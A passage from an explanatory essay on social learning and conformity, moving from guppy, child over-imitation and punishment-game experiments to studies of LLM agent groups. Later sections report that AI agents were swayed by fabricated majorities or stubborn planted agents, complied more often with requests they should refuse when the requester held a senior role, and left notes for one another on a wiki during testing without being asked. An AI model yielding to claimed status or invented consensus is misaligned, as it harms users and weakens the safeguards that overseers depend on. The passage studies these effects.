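What they had learned is less clear. Bates and Chappell, in *Inhibition of optimal behavior by social transmission in the guppy depends on shoaling*, repeated the experiment, then tested each untrained fish alone. Fish that took the long route in a group tended to take the short one alone. Evidently they could find the better route but stayed with the others. Kendal, Coolen and Laland, in *Adaptive Trade-offs in the Use of Social and Personal Information*, explain that a small fish on its own is easy prey, so guppies are reluctant to leave their shoal. This resembles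 the marriage game, because the whole shoal would save energy by switching, but a fish that switches alone gives up the safety of the group.

Kendal and colleagues describe another experiment in which guppies had to choose between their own experience and the example of others. Each fish learned that one feeder always had food and a second was always empty, and then watched a shoal eating at the second. When both feeders were in open water, the fish chose the one where they had always found food. When that feeder was behind a barrier, so that eating there meant losing sight of the shoal, they chose the other. Fish that hadn't watched the shoal eat also avoided the barrier, but they were slower to try the other feeder. In *Social learning strategies* (2004), Laland had argued on theoretical grounds that animals should copy selectively, as these guppies did.

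A habit that depends on the presence of others may not last long after they leave. Brown and Laland (2002), in *Social learning of a novel avoidance task in the guppy*, found that untrained fish overwhelmingly followed trained ones through one of two escape routes. Once the trained fish were gone, the others used both routes equally often. They still escaped faster than fish that had never had trained companions, so they had learned something useful about escaping even though they lost the arbitrary preference for one route.

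### Copying steps that do nothing

People sometimes keep the arbitrary part too. Over-imitation means copying visible actions that don't help achieve the goal. In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried hard to stop children from doing it. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers, for example by tapping a jar with a feather and then unscrewing the lid, and praised children who recognised that the feather was unnecessary. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent box, again adding steps that visibly did nothing. He told the child to get the turtle out however they liked, and left the room.

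The children still tended to copy the useless steps. On one box, the odds of performing the useless step were 147 times as high for children who had watched the adult as for children who had not. On two other boxes, they were about 22 and 5 times as high. Children who worked the boxes out for themselves rarely performed the extra steps, so the copying wasn't due to the boxes being too difficult. The children who had been best at spotting useless actions during training copied as much as the rest.

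Next, the experimenter pretended that the study was over and, apparently in a hurry, asked the child to check whether an assistant had put the turtles back. On two of the three boxes, the children copied about as often as before. On the third they copied less, but still performed the useless step four times as often as children who hadn't seen the adult do it. In a separate test, directly warning children to ignore anything "silly and extra" made no clear difference to how often they copied.

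Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be part of how an unfamiliar object works. Their last experiment supports this. An adult performed a useless action on one half of an object and a useful action on the other half. Children often copied both actions when a connector joined the halves, but when a visible gap meant the first action couldn't affect the second half, they copied the useless action no more than expected by chance. If they had copied only to please the adult or to join in a game, the gap shouldn't have mattered.

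A healing ritual has no such visible gap. A patient can't see that a sacrifice fails to reach a spirit, so the check that protected these children wouldn't protect the patient. Over-imitation could also explain how a harmful step survives within a useful procedure. A family that copies a whole funeral or fever treatment doesn't have to work out which parts help.

Children take some account of effort. When the adult turned a wire cage by an awkward handle, 78 percent of the children who copied the pointless turn found an easier way to do it. The hurried follow-up also reduced copying on one box. But pulling out a bolt takes a child a few seconds, which is very different from injuring a daughter. These experiments show that people copy useless steps that take little time or effort, but they can't show how much pain or expense would stop them.

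*Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes children as adjusting their copying to whether they are learning a practical skill or a social convention. It also describes the theory that children over-imitate because they want to belong. Both this theory and the explanation from Lyons and colleagues can be true. A child may copy one needless step because it seems to make the box work, and another because it seems to be a local custom.

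People also over-imitate strangers who aren't teaching them anything, so belonging can't fully explain the behavior. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a puzzle box in Edinburgh Zoo and had an assistant, posing as a visitor, open it with some useless steps. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched copied every useless step, without knowing they were in an experiment. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites findings that adults copy such steps more faithfully than preschool children.

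The habit is stronger in some societies than in others. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* reports that San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal children in Australia over-imitated as often as children in Brisbane. Among the Aka, who are also hunter-gatherers, children aged four to seven over-imitated far less than the children of neighbouring Ngandu farmers, but the Aka children were still more likely than not to perform the useless actions.

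Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) warn in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* that small details of these studies may affect the results. In most of them, an unfamiliar adult demonstrates a puzzle box with a prize inside. Researchers often record only whether a child performed an action, so one, three and five taps all get the same score. Marin and colleagues also point out that hardly any experiments use actions without a visible result, although many rituals consist of such actions. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the customs where over-imitation might do the most harm.

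### The same songs in separate worlds

In a puzzle-box experiment, the researcher decides which practice people see. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), the participants' own choices determined what became popular. On a website, 14,341 people could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some chose without any information about others. Each of the rest visited one of several separate copies of the market, called "worlds", and could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

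Different songs became hits in different worlds. When the site showed people each other's choices more prominently, the gap between hits and failures grew, and hits became harder to predict. Quality, judged by the choices people made independently, only loosely limited a song's success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

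Neighbouring villages might develop different customs in the same way, through a few early choices that others copied. But if the worst songs rarely succeed, popularity alone probably won't spread an obviously terrible custom very far. A listener knows within a minute whether a song is bad, while a woman at a Fore funeral feast had no such warning that the custom was harmful.

These results don't require a conformist bias. If two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener copies an earlier download picked at random, the copying is unbiased. Yet after thousands of downloads, the first song is as likely to have about 90 percent of them as about 50 percent. Early luck is enough to produce a lopsided market, and another run could easily favour the other song.

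### Measuring conformity and prestige

To show a conformist bias, an experiment has to find that people choose the majority option more often than its share among those they observed. This is hard to measure because people also use their own judgement. Suppose a participant observes ten people, and seven choose a blue door. An unbiased copier chooses blue 70 percent of the time, and a conformist might do so 85 percent of the time. If participants copy on only half of their turns and toss a coin on the others, these figures fall to 60 and 67.5 percent, so the conformist looks unbiased. Unbiased copiers can also look like conformists. If blue is the better door, and participants copy on half of their turns and use their own judgement on the others, choosing correctly 90 percent of the time when they do, unbiased copiers choose blue 80 percent of the time overall.

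Perhaps partly for this reason, the evidence is mixed. In *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors, is predicted to sustain cultural variation*, Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024) cite several experiments that found a conformist bias in adults. In one of them, people followed the majority even when they knew that conditions might have changed. Another study of adults found no such bias. In one study of children, three- and four-year-olds tended to go against the majority unless it was unanimous, while seven-year-olds conformed strongly. In another study of children, conformity became clear only in the early teens.

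People therefore probably follow majorities disproportionately sometimes, but probably not always or to a fixed degree. This weakens conformity as an explanation of harmful customs, because a bias that is weak or appears only in some situations can protect a slightly harmful custom but not a very harmful one.

Another difficulty, according to Manning and colleagues, is that even a small preference that everyone shares, such as a liking for one colour, adds up as people learn from each other. In an earlier model, such a preference tended to outweigh conformity unless conformity was strong. Experiments have also found conformist copying in birds and fruit flies, which have nothing like the variety of human customs. Manning and colleagues' own model suggests that rewarding people who follow a norm and punishing those who don't maintains arbitrary customs better than conformity does. The Turkana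 of East Africa, for example, beat men who fail to join dangerous cattle raids. Other species hardly ever enforce norms.

The effect of prestige is similarly hard to measure, because a respected person is often also skilled, familiar or successful. The experiment with the Ming dynasty expert avoided part of this problem, because the expert's reputation had nothing to do with student activism. However, participants lost nothing by changing their opinions. Marin and colleagues report mixed findings on whom children copy. In some studies, children over-imitate familiar people more, while in others they over-imitate strangers, or even puppets and robots, more.

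The puzzle-box studies also suggest that people may copy someone whose skill they don't much respect. In Lyons and colleagues' study, children earned praise for noticing that an experimenter had performed a series of pointless actions, but they still copied him on the next box. A better test of prestige would show people a celebrated player with a poor score and an unknown player with a good one. If many of them still copied the celebrated player, and lost money by doing so, that would be much closer to how a respected family might spread a harmful custom.

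### Criticising people for being right

People may both follow and enforce a custom they privately dislike. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) studied this with a wine tasting. Participants compared three samples that were really the same wine, one with vinegar added. Other tasters working for the researchers praised the sample with vinegar, and about half of the real participants went along with them.

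An unbiased copier who had heard only praise would have praised the wine every time, so a copying rate of one half is too low to count as conformist bias in the strict sense. The result does show that many people will publicly contradict their own senses. Those who had given in then publicly criticised a lone taster who correctly disagreed with the group.

Willer and colleagues argue that people do this to look sincere. Someone who praises bad wine may worry that others will see through it, and criticise the dissenter to make the praise more convincing. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan write in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that, if this argument is right, onlookers find an enforcer more sincere than someone who merely complies, even though the enforcer is more likely to have broken the norm in private. A norm will then have enforcers as long as the group has insecure members who need to prove themselves.

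This offers a possible answer to the second-order free-rider problem, the question of why anyone would bother to punish. Enforcers gain a better reputation, so enforcement is poor evidence that they support the practice. A grandmother who gossips about an uncut girl may believe in cutting, or she may be afraid that people will notice her own doubts. If everyone in a village enforces the practice out of that fear, each of them will think the others believe in it.

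### Paying to punish the sensible

Boyd and Richerson's punishment model implies that people could enforce any rule, however foolish. Klaus Abbink and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*. They put 232 students at Monash University in Melbourne into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 30 units of money and could put up to 20 into a shared account. In most experiments of this type, the group gains when its members contribute, but here contributions brought the group either no gain or a loss.

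In the wasteful version, each unit in the account paid 0.2 units to every member. A player who put in 10 units got 2 back and gave 2 to each of the other three, so the group turned 10 units into 8. The best thing for everyone was to contribute nothing. In half of the groups, players could also punish each other after seeing everyone's contributions. Each point of punishment cost the punisher 1 unit and the victim 3.

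| Effect of each unit contributed | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Group breaks even | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Group loses 0.2 units | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Contributions started fairly high in all the groups, but they soon declined without punishment and stayed higher with it. Almost three-quarters of the players who could punish did so at least once, and it was mostly people who contributed more than the others punishing people who contributed less. The punishment is unlikely to have been revenge, since the players didn't know who had punished them and the computer shuffled their labels every round.

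Over the whole game, each player in the wasteful version lost 10.8 units through the extra contributions. Punishment probably caused a larger loss. The average group handed out 39 punishment points in the first 19 rounds, and each point destroyed 4 units in total, which comes to about another 39 units per player. A few very punitive groups raise this average, and half of the groups handed out 12 points or fewer.

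The researchers then showed the game to another 115 students and paid them for guessing how most others would judge each contribution. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, even though it was the best choice for the group. Students who saw the record of a group that punished often tended to condemn giving nothing more strongly, so punishment may help sustain people's belief that a norm is morally right, as well as making them obey it.

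The result partly supports the model. The students probably arrived with ordinary ideas about fairness and generosity, which are useful in most of life, and applied them where they did damage. Abbink and colleagues compare this to Christmas presents, which can be both generous and wasteful. The result shows that punishment can keep a good rule going in a situation where it has become harmful, but not that people would enforce a completely arbitrary rule, such as a ban on washing, that nobody had any reason to believe in.

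Counting only the money may also make the norm look worse than it is. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* proposes that people who follow a wasteful norm may build trust that helps them when they deal with each other later. Abbink's players had no later dealings, so following the norm could only lose them money.

### Small stakes and strangers

A unit in the punishment game was worth four Australian cents, so the wasteful contributions cost each player about 43 cents, while average earnings were nearly 36 dollars. Experiments with such small stakes could overstate conformity, since a taster might refuse to praise the wine if it were poisonous instead of sour. The experiments could also understate conformity, because a taster who dissents need never see the others again. A mother who refuses to cut her daughter has to live with her neighbours afterwards, so people might give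 in much more readily to neighbours than to strangers in a laboratory.

The sessions are also short. The punishment game took about an hour, with the same four players throughout, whereas a custom has to survive the arrival of people who had no part in starting it. The guppy experiment tested this by replacing the founders. Researchers could do the same with the punishment game by replacing one player every few rounds, to see whether newcomers learn to contribute and then punish later arrivals who don't. Researchers could also let players move to a group that contributes nothing. Most people would presumably leave once they saw that the other group earned much more, and a wasteful rule might then last only where people lose more by leaving than by obeying.

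## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can repeat an experiment with AI agents just by running the program again, whereas they have to recruit more people to repeat a laboratory game with new players or a different starting majority. They can also start the same group of agents under many different conditions, and remove the cause of a change to see whether the change lasts.

### Groups that lock into a majority view

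In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 50 agents that all ran the same language model. Each agent started with one of two opposing opinions, such as "pro-immigration" or "anti-immigration". At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions under random names, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and didn't see their own previous answers. The researchers tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, such as pizza versus pasta.

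One of the models was Google's Gemma 3 27B. When its agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the groups consistently settled on self-identification. When 70 percent started with biological sex classification, some groups settled on it and others on self-identification. When 90 percent started with it, virtually every group settled on it. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma's agents settled on renewable energy from every starting split.

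De Marzo and colleagues found that one rule described almost all the models and opinion pairs. Let m be the share of agents who support the first opinion minus the share who support the second, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between −1 and 1. β is the strength of the majority's pull. At β = 0 an agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it sides with the majority. h is the model's own preference, which is positive if it favours the first opinion. Since h is added to m, it has the same effect as extra supporters of the preferred opinion. With β = 2 and no preference, an agent that sees a 70 percent majority joins it 83 percent of the time, which is a conformist bias in the strict sense.

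If agents choose the first opinion with probability P, the gap between the two camps tends towards 2P − 1, which equals tanh(β(m + h)). The group therefore stays where it is when

m = tanh(β(m + h))

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent facing an even split picks its preferred opinion 60 percent of the time. But if 95 percent of the group starts with the other opinion, an agent joins that majority 96 percent of the time, and the group settles with more than 96 percent of its members holding the opinion they don't prefer. The tipping point is about 60 percent, and if fewer agents than that hold the other opinion, the group drifts back to the preferred one. Conformist copying in people has a similar threshold, except that harm pulls against the majority there, while the agents' own preference does so here.

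If h is 0.3, an agent facing an even split picks its preferred opinion 77 percent of the time. A majority of 95 percent against that preference now shrinks to 92 percent, then 89, and eventually collapses. Somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, the locked-in state stops being possible. De Marzo and colleagues find this critical value by working out when the locked-in state and the tipping point merge:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

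Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the critical preference is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. At that strength, an agent facing an even split picks its preferred opinion about 74 percent of the time, so a large enough majority can override even a fairly clear preference. If β is 1 or less, a group can't lock in against its preference.

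By this formula, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs were at risk with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent with Google's Gemini and about 30 percent with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The researchers tested the formula on 20 pairs for each model, starting groups with 95 percent of agents holding the opinion they did not prefer. The formula correctly predicted for which pairs the groups would stay locked in and for which they would recover.

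A group could also keep a new opinion after the agents that introduced it were removed. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, and later took them out again. On the question about gender, the group kept the stubborn agents' opinion, although none of the remaining agents could remember them. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced no lasting change. In the most vulnerable cases, fewer than 10 percent stubborn agents were enough to change a group's opinion. The researchers add that an attacker might not need any real agents, since an invented list of other agents' opinions could sway a single agent in the same way.

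These were pairs of opinions, however, and the researchers didn't measure any harm. An agent that supports pasta although it prefers pizza has lost nothing, and many of the political questions have no agreed answer. The experiment shows agents acting against their own preference, which is one of the two ways copying can harm an AI agent, but it doesn't show that they did any task worse. The agents also saw only other agents' opinions, which probably exaggerates the majority's influence. The versions of Gemini and ChatGPT were small and did little or no reasoning before they answered. The S-shaped rule held for all five wordings of the instructions that the researchers tried, but β and h changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

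Within the same family, the larger model tended to follow the majority more strongly, so being larger and more capable didn't make models safer. Tests with up to 500 agents suggested that a model's own preference matters less in a larger group, perhaps because a longer list of opinions takes up more of what the agent reads.

### Giving up a right answer

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which following the majority made answers worse. The researchers used only questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then showed it a conversation in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer. The model often switched to the wrong answer, especially when the majority was large or the model was unsure.

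An agent might do this because it takes the majority's answer as evidence. Anagnou and Salge also describe a study by Bito and colleagues in which models voted on questions with no correct answer. The models conformed more when told that the others had extra information, as one would expect if they treated the others' votes as evidence. But five of the six models also conformed more under social pressure, such as when their vote was public instead of secret, or when the others were colleagues they would keep working with.

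Models don't always follow the majority, though. In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) asked three models for advice on a game. Both players gain $3 if at least one of them does a job that costs $1.50, and they split the cost if both do it. The researchers told the models what percentage of the user's community believed it was good to do the job. As that percentage rose, the models generally became less likely to recommend doing the job. This is shrewd advice, because a player whose partner will do the job earns $3 by doing nothing and only $2.25 by helping.

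When the models were told that the user also cared about fitting in with the community and being consistent, they instead became more likely to recommend the job as more people approved of it. Information about a majority can therefore make a model more or less likely to agree with it, depending on what the model has been told to value. These models also reasoned before answering and had sums of money to compare. Either difference could explain why they didn't simply side with the majority, as most of De Marzo and colleagues' agents did.

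### Conventions in small and large groups

Agents can also come to behave alike because each does better by matching the others. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested this with a naming game, which Anagnou and Salge describe in detail. In each round, the researchers paired 24 agents at random, and each agent picked one of ten names. Each agent gained 100 points if its name matched its partner's and lost 50 if it didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

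The groups reliably settled on a single name, and different runs could end with different names. This is a coordination norm, because once a name is common, an agent that uses another one loses points. Some names also became the norm more often than individual agents' choices would suggest, so testing agents one at a time wouldn't have predicted the result. A worse name could presumably last in the same way, as footbinding did in Mackie's account, but the experiment didn't test this because all the names were worth the same number of points.

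A follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), examined how group size affects the outcome. According to Anagnou and Salge, it used four models and eleven pairs of competing words. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that individual agents already had, or create one where they had none. After a reversal, the group settles on the word its members individually like less, even without a stubborn minority or outside attacker pushing them towards it.

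In small groups, luck could decide which word the agents settled on, just as a village founded by ten people can end up with a custom that most of its region doesn't follow. As groups grew, the shared preference had a stronger effect, and above a certain size every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. To study such large groups, the researchers measured how often each model chose each word in a given situation and used simple simulated agents that chose with the same probabilities. A company could therefore see a harmless mixture of outcomes when it tests ten agents together, but get the same unwanted outcome every time when it runs thousands.

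Anagnou and Salge point out that the experimenters gave the agents their reason to agree. An agent told to earn points will naturally try to match in a game that awards points for matching. The naming game shows that AI agents can maintain a convention when they have such an incentive, but not which conventions they would form without one. For example, an agent that buys supplies for a company may be told to get a good deal and have a trained tendency to be helpful to the seller, but receive no score for either.

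### Agents that may have read about the experiment

Researchers have known since at least the 1990s that rewarding matching choices produces conventions, and language models' training text probably includes this finding. Critics therefore argued that the results of the naming game look just like "data leakage", meaning that the agents may be replaying known experiments from their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Ashery and colleagues, 2025) accepted that more work was needed and pointed to early results on how groups of models differ from single ones.

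The study of group size makes it less likely that the agents were reciting a known result. A model may have read that players of the naming game end up agreeing, but it is unlikely to have read how large a group must be before one particular word always beats another. The agents could still have learned from their training text that people in such games try to match their partners, and then done the same in any situation that looks like a game.

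Hiding what an experiment is about may not stop agents from recognising it. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulation of the El Farol Bar, a well-known puzzle about when to go to a bar that may be crowded. Shortening the name to "Bar" didn't change the agents' behaviour, but they could still have recognised the puzzle from its structure.

Whether agents are replaying an old experiment may not matter to someone who runs thousands of them, since the outcome is the same. It matters more for predicting what agents will do in a situation nobody has written about.

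### Newcomers that copy too much

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this difficulty by making up 48 arbitrary rules that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Two agents knew and followed the rule. A newcomer who hadn't been told the rule then joined them to answer difficult exam questions. If its message followed the rule, the other two shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. If not, they replied only "No response."

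Newcomers that could only look back at their last ten debates mostly failed to work out the rule. The researchers therefore gave the newcomer a helper model that studied earlier conversations and edited the newcomer's messages to fit in. This worked much better, although the results varied a lot with the kind of rule and the choice of helper model.

Next, the researchers gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the real rule was to include a certain symbol in every message, and the habits were to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The helper concluded that every message needed all four. Helpers that followed the real rule better generally copied more of the needless habits, and many helpers copied the habits more often than they followed the rule.

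Some of this is unsurprising, because one type of helper was instructed to make the newcomer's messages consistent with those of the other agents, which is close to an order to copy everything. Copying everything is also sensible when it has no drawback, because a message that contains every local habit is sure to contain the one that matters. Helpers that looked at which messages the group had accepted or rejected copied fewer needless habits, but still copied some.

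Wynn and colleagues then made copying interfere with the task. They limited the newcomer to 200 words per message, told the newcomer and the helper about this limit, and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before each answer. An agent that copied the sonnet might have no words left for the exam question. Nearly all the helpers did much worse at answering questions and at following the real rule. With Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best model for the job, both results fell by more than half.

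The researchers infer from these falls that the helpers kept copying the habits despite the penalty. This is the most plausible explanation, since results fell furthest for the helpers that had previously copied the most needless habits. But the limit itself could have lowered results somewhat, because a short message leaves less room for reasoning and makes it impossible to follow a rule that requires long answers. Counting the sonnets the newcomers wrote would provide stronger evidence.

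Young children also copy needless steps, but Wynn and colleagues cite an experiment in which preschoolers copied fewer of them when copying them used up something valuable. If AI agents don't make that adjustment, a wasteful habit could spread more easily among them than among people. But the experiment with AI agents had only one newcomer at a time, so it doesn't show whether a newcomer that had picked up the sonnets would pass them on to the next.

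### Titles, experts and stubborn agents

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) tested whether agents defer to a partner with higher status. Each agent ran on either GPT-4.1 nano or the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, both from OpenAI. Two agents read the same film review and each rated how positive it was. They then saw each other's ratings and could change their own. In some pairs, the instructions called one agent the senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee. For each combination of models and titles, Barkett ran about 500 pairs and counted how often each agent moved its rating towards its partner's.

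| Pair | Titles | First agent gives way | Second agent gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the stronger model | First senior, second junior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies of the stronger model | Equal | 42% | 44% |
| Stronger model first, weaker second | First senior, second junior | 37% | 78% |
| Stronger model first, weaker second | First junior, second senior | 77% | 74% |
| Stronger model first, weaker second | Equal | 76% | 78% |
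| Stronger model first, weaker second | None | 76% | 75% |

Titles made a large difference to how often identical agents gave way. But when the weaker of two models was called senior, both gave way about as often as before. Barkett concludes that ability can override assigned status.

The titles clearly failed in those pairs, but it is less clear that ability was the reason. If agents deferred to ability, the weaker model would probably have given way more often when there were no titles, but both gave way equally often. Different models may disagree more often than identical ones. An agent can move towards its partner only if their first ratings differ, so two identical agents would have fewer opportunities to give way.

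The wording of the titles also mattered. In Barkett's pilot, which described the agents' credentials and experience, the two agents differed by only 6 percentage points, which could have been chance. The difference rose to 35 points when the instructions said whose judgement took precedence. Barkett suggests that the models were following an instruction about whom to listen to rather than responding to prestige. Their training data probably included accounts of the 1972 experiment with American airmen that Barkett adapted, so the training-data objection applies here too. Barkett replies that the models didn't behave as people do in such experiments, where status can outweigh signs of competence.

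In *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), an agent called "General Public" discussed with a second agent which of two pieces of writing was better. The researchers changed only the second agent's title. With OpenAI's GPT-4o on one set of texts, titles of formal office, such as judge or foreman, raised agreement with the second agent's first verdict by less than 2 percentage points on average. Titles that suggested expertise or personal respect, such as specialist or mentor, raised it by about 8 points.

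Choi and colleagues found that the pair tended to end up where the titled agent had started because the titled agent held firmly to its opinion while the ordinary one was flexible, not because the ordinary one actively deferred. When the titled agent called the two texts equally good, its partner didn't follow. Similarly, when Barkett gave the stronger model the senior title, the stronger model gave way half as often, while the weaker one gave way no more than before. A title can therefore work by making its holder stubborn. Prestige bias in people is different because the preference belongs to the person who copies. But the result may be much the same, since a few stubborn agents can sway a whole group.

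Status can also weaken an agent's refusal to do something harmful. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave agents from six models roles such as principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef. In all six, an agent persuaded its partner more often when it had the higher-status role. The success rate rose from 25 to 31 percent with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, and from 16 to 18 percent with GPT-5. Larger models generally showed smaller differences.

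The researchers also had one agent ask the other for something it should refuse. Agents complied slightly more often when the requester had a higher-ranking role. GPT-5, for example, complied in 7.4 percent of cases instead of 5.2 percent. Some of the requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke. Over thousands of requests, though, even this small difference would lead an agent to comply noticeably more times with a supposed superior.

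### Copying whoever earns the most

People may also copy each other's choice of AI assistant. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the common good. The models had written their strategies in advance, first in words and then as computer code. After each set of games, every user looked at one other user picked at random. The more that other user had earned, the more likely the first was to switch to the same model and instruction.

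In the first game, each assistant in a group of four could keep 1 unit or contribute it to a fund that doubled the money and shared it equally among them. If all four contribute, each gets 2. If one keeps its unit, it gets 2.5 and the other three get 1.5. If nobody contributes, each gets 1. An assistant that keeps its unit always earns more than the contributors in its own group, so users who compare earnings have reason to copy it, and everyone becomes poorer as more of them do.

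The other two games pose similar problems. In one, the group avoids a disaster if at least half of its members contribute. In the other, assistants harvest a shared resource that grows back only if enough of them limit how much they take. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare measures total earnings on a scale from 0 percent, the worst possible, to 100 percent, the best.

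| Game | Groups of 4: users choosing the common good | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: users choosing the common good | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups did better partly because some of them consisted entirely of cooperative assistants, which almost never happens in a group of 64. In the first game, members of an entirely cooperative group earn 2 each, twice as much as members of an entirely selfish group, so other users have reason to copy them too.

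A coordination norm can end for good once enough people switch together, but a joint switch wouldn't last with the shared fund. Even if all 64 users agreed to contribute, each would gain by going back to a selfish assistant, so the group would need some way to reward or punish its members.

Willis and colleagues assumed that users copy success, so their simulation isn't evidence that real users do. People may stay with a familiar brand or find switching troublesome, and some care about more than what their assistant earns. The assistants also couldn't talk to each other, build reputations or change their strategies between games.

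In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let agents communicate in a limited way. The agents fished from a shared lake and had to work out for themselves how their catches affected the stock. They could punish each other at some loss to themselves. In the full version, they also saw how well some of the others were doing, and at the end of each round they proposed rules for the whole group and voted on them. The simulation ended when the fish ran out, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

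The researchers then removed the information about others' success, the votes, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from successful members lasted 18, and groups that could only vote lasted 27. Groups that started with selfish attitudes lasted 38 rounds if they could only vote, which was sometimes longer than groups with both did.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents imitate whoever is doing best in the short term. An agent that overfishes gets the best results until the fish run out. A vote may help because it makes agents consider what everyone should do, and the winning rule then guides how they fish and how they punish.

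Voting didn't always have the advantage. With GPT-4o, groups that could only vote lasted 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other models in the test. Learning from successful members also worked better in some groups that started out unselfish, presumably because their most successful agents sometimes fished sustainably. Each combination was run only ten times, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

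### Group behaviour without imitation

Agents can end up behaving alike without copying each other. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, point out that group members who all contribute generously may be imitating each other, acting on shared expectations, or hoping for good treatment in return. In their experiment, 12 agents in groups of four could contribute up to 10 units per round to a shared account. In one version, the researchers also asked each agent privately what others usually gave and what people ought to give, and let it see its own answers in later rounds.

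Asking these questions raised contributions in all four models tested, by an average of 0.6 to 1.4 units. The questions gave the agents no new example to copy, so imitation is a poor explanation for the increase. Discussion within the groups didn't reliably raise contributions any further, but it brought the agents' views of what was typical much closer together. A researcher who saw only that the agents' contributions had become similar could easily have attributed the similarity to copying.

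A team of agents could also do harm without any copying, if each member left a problem to the others. Suppose three agents review some software, and each skips the security check because it assumes that another agent has done it. Hiding the agents' answers from each other might stop them from copying a mistake, but it wouldn't stop them from skipping the check.

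## Records of AI agents copying each other outside the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers decide what agents see and can choose. Elsewhere, agents come across each other's writing while doing other tasks, and usually nobody knows what they saw. A small public wiki, a website anyone can edit, is a rare exception.

In May and June 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on series of timed questions, the agents began leaving notes for each other on the wiki, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent worked for an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so it could pass on what it had learned to later agents only through the wiki. This resembles the guppy experiment, in which untrained fish gradually replaced the founders, but the agents were replaced much faster.

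The wiki stored the full text of each page after every edit, so researchers can reconstruct what an agent could have seen just before it wrote, both on the page it was editing and in the list of recent edits. They can almost never do this for human customs. A survey can show that a mother cut her daughter, but not which families she had watched beforehand.

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used this record to study how each new agent chose where to write, what to call itself and how to phrase its notes. They analysed the 1,201 usernames used to write on at least one page about the test. Adding the other 1,898 usernames didn't change the main results. Usernames don't match agents exactly, because an agent could rename itself and several agents sometimes used the same name.

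### Copying what was in view

Most newcomers wrote on a page that somebody had just edited, and the rest started a new page. If a page accounted for 20 of the last 100 edits, a newcomer picked it about a fifth of the time. A slope of 1 would mean that an agent's chance of picking a page rose exactly in line with the page's share of recent edits. Across all pages, the slope was 0.87.

A page with many recent edits has usually also attracted many writers, so the agents might have been following popularity rather than recent activity. To separate the two, De Marzo and colleagues compared pages that had attracted similar numbers of writers. Agents were about eight times as likely to choose a page with ten recent edits as a page with one. Among pages with similar numbers of recent edits, the number of previous writers made little difference beyond the first few, so the choice depended mainly on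 whether a page was in view at that moment.

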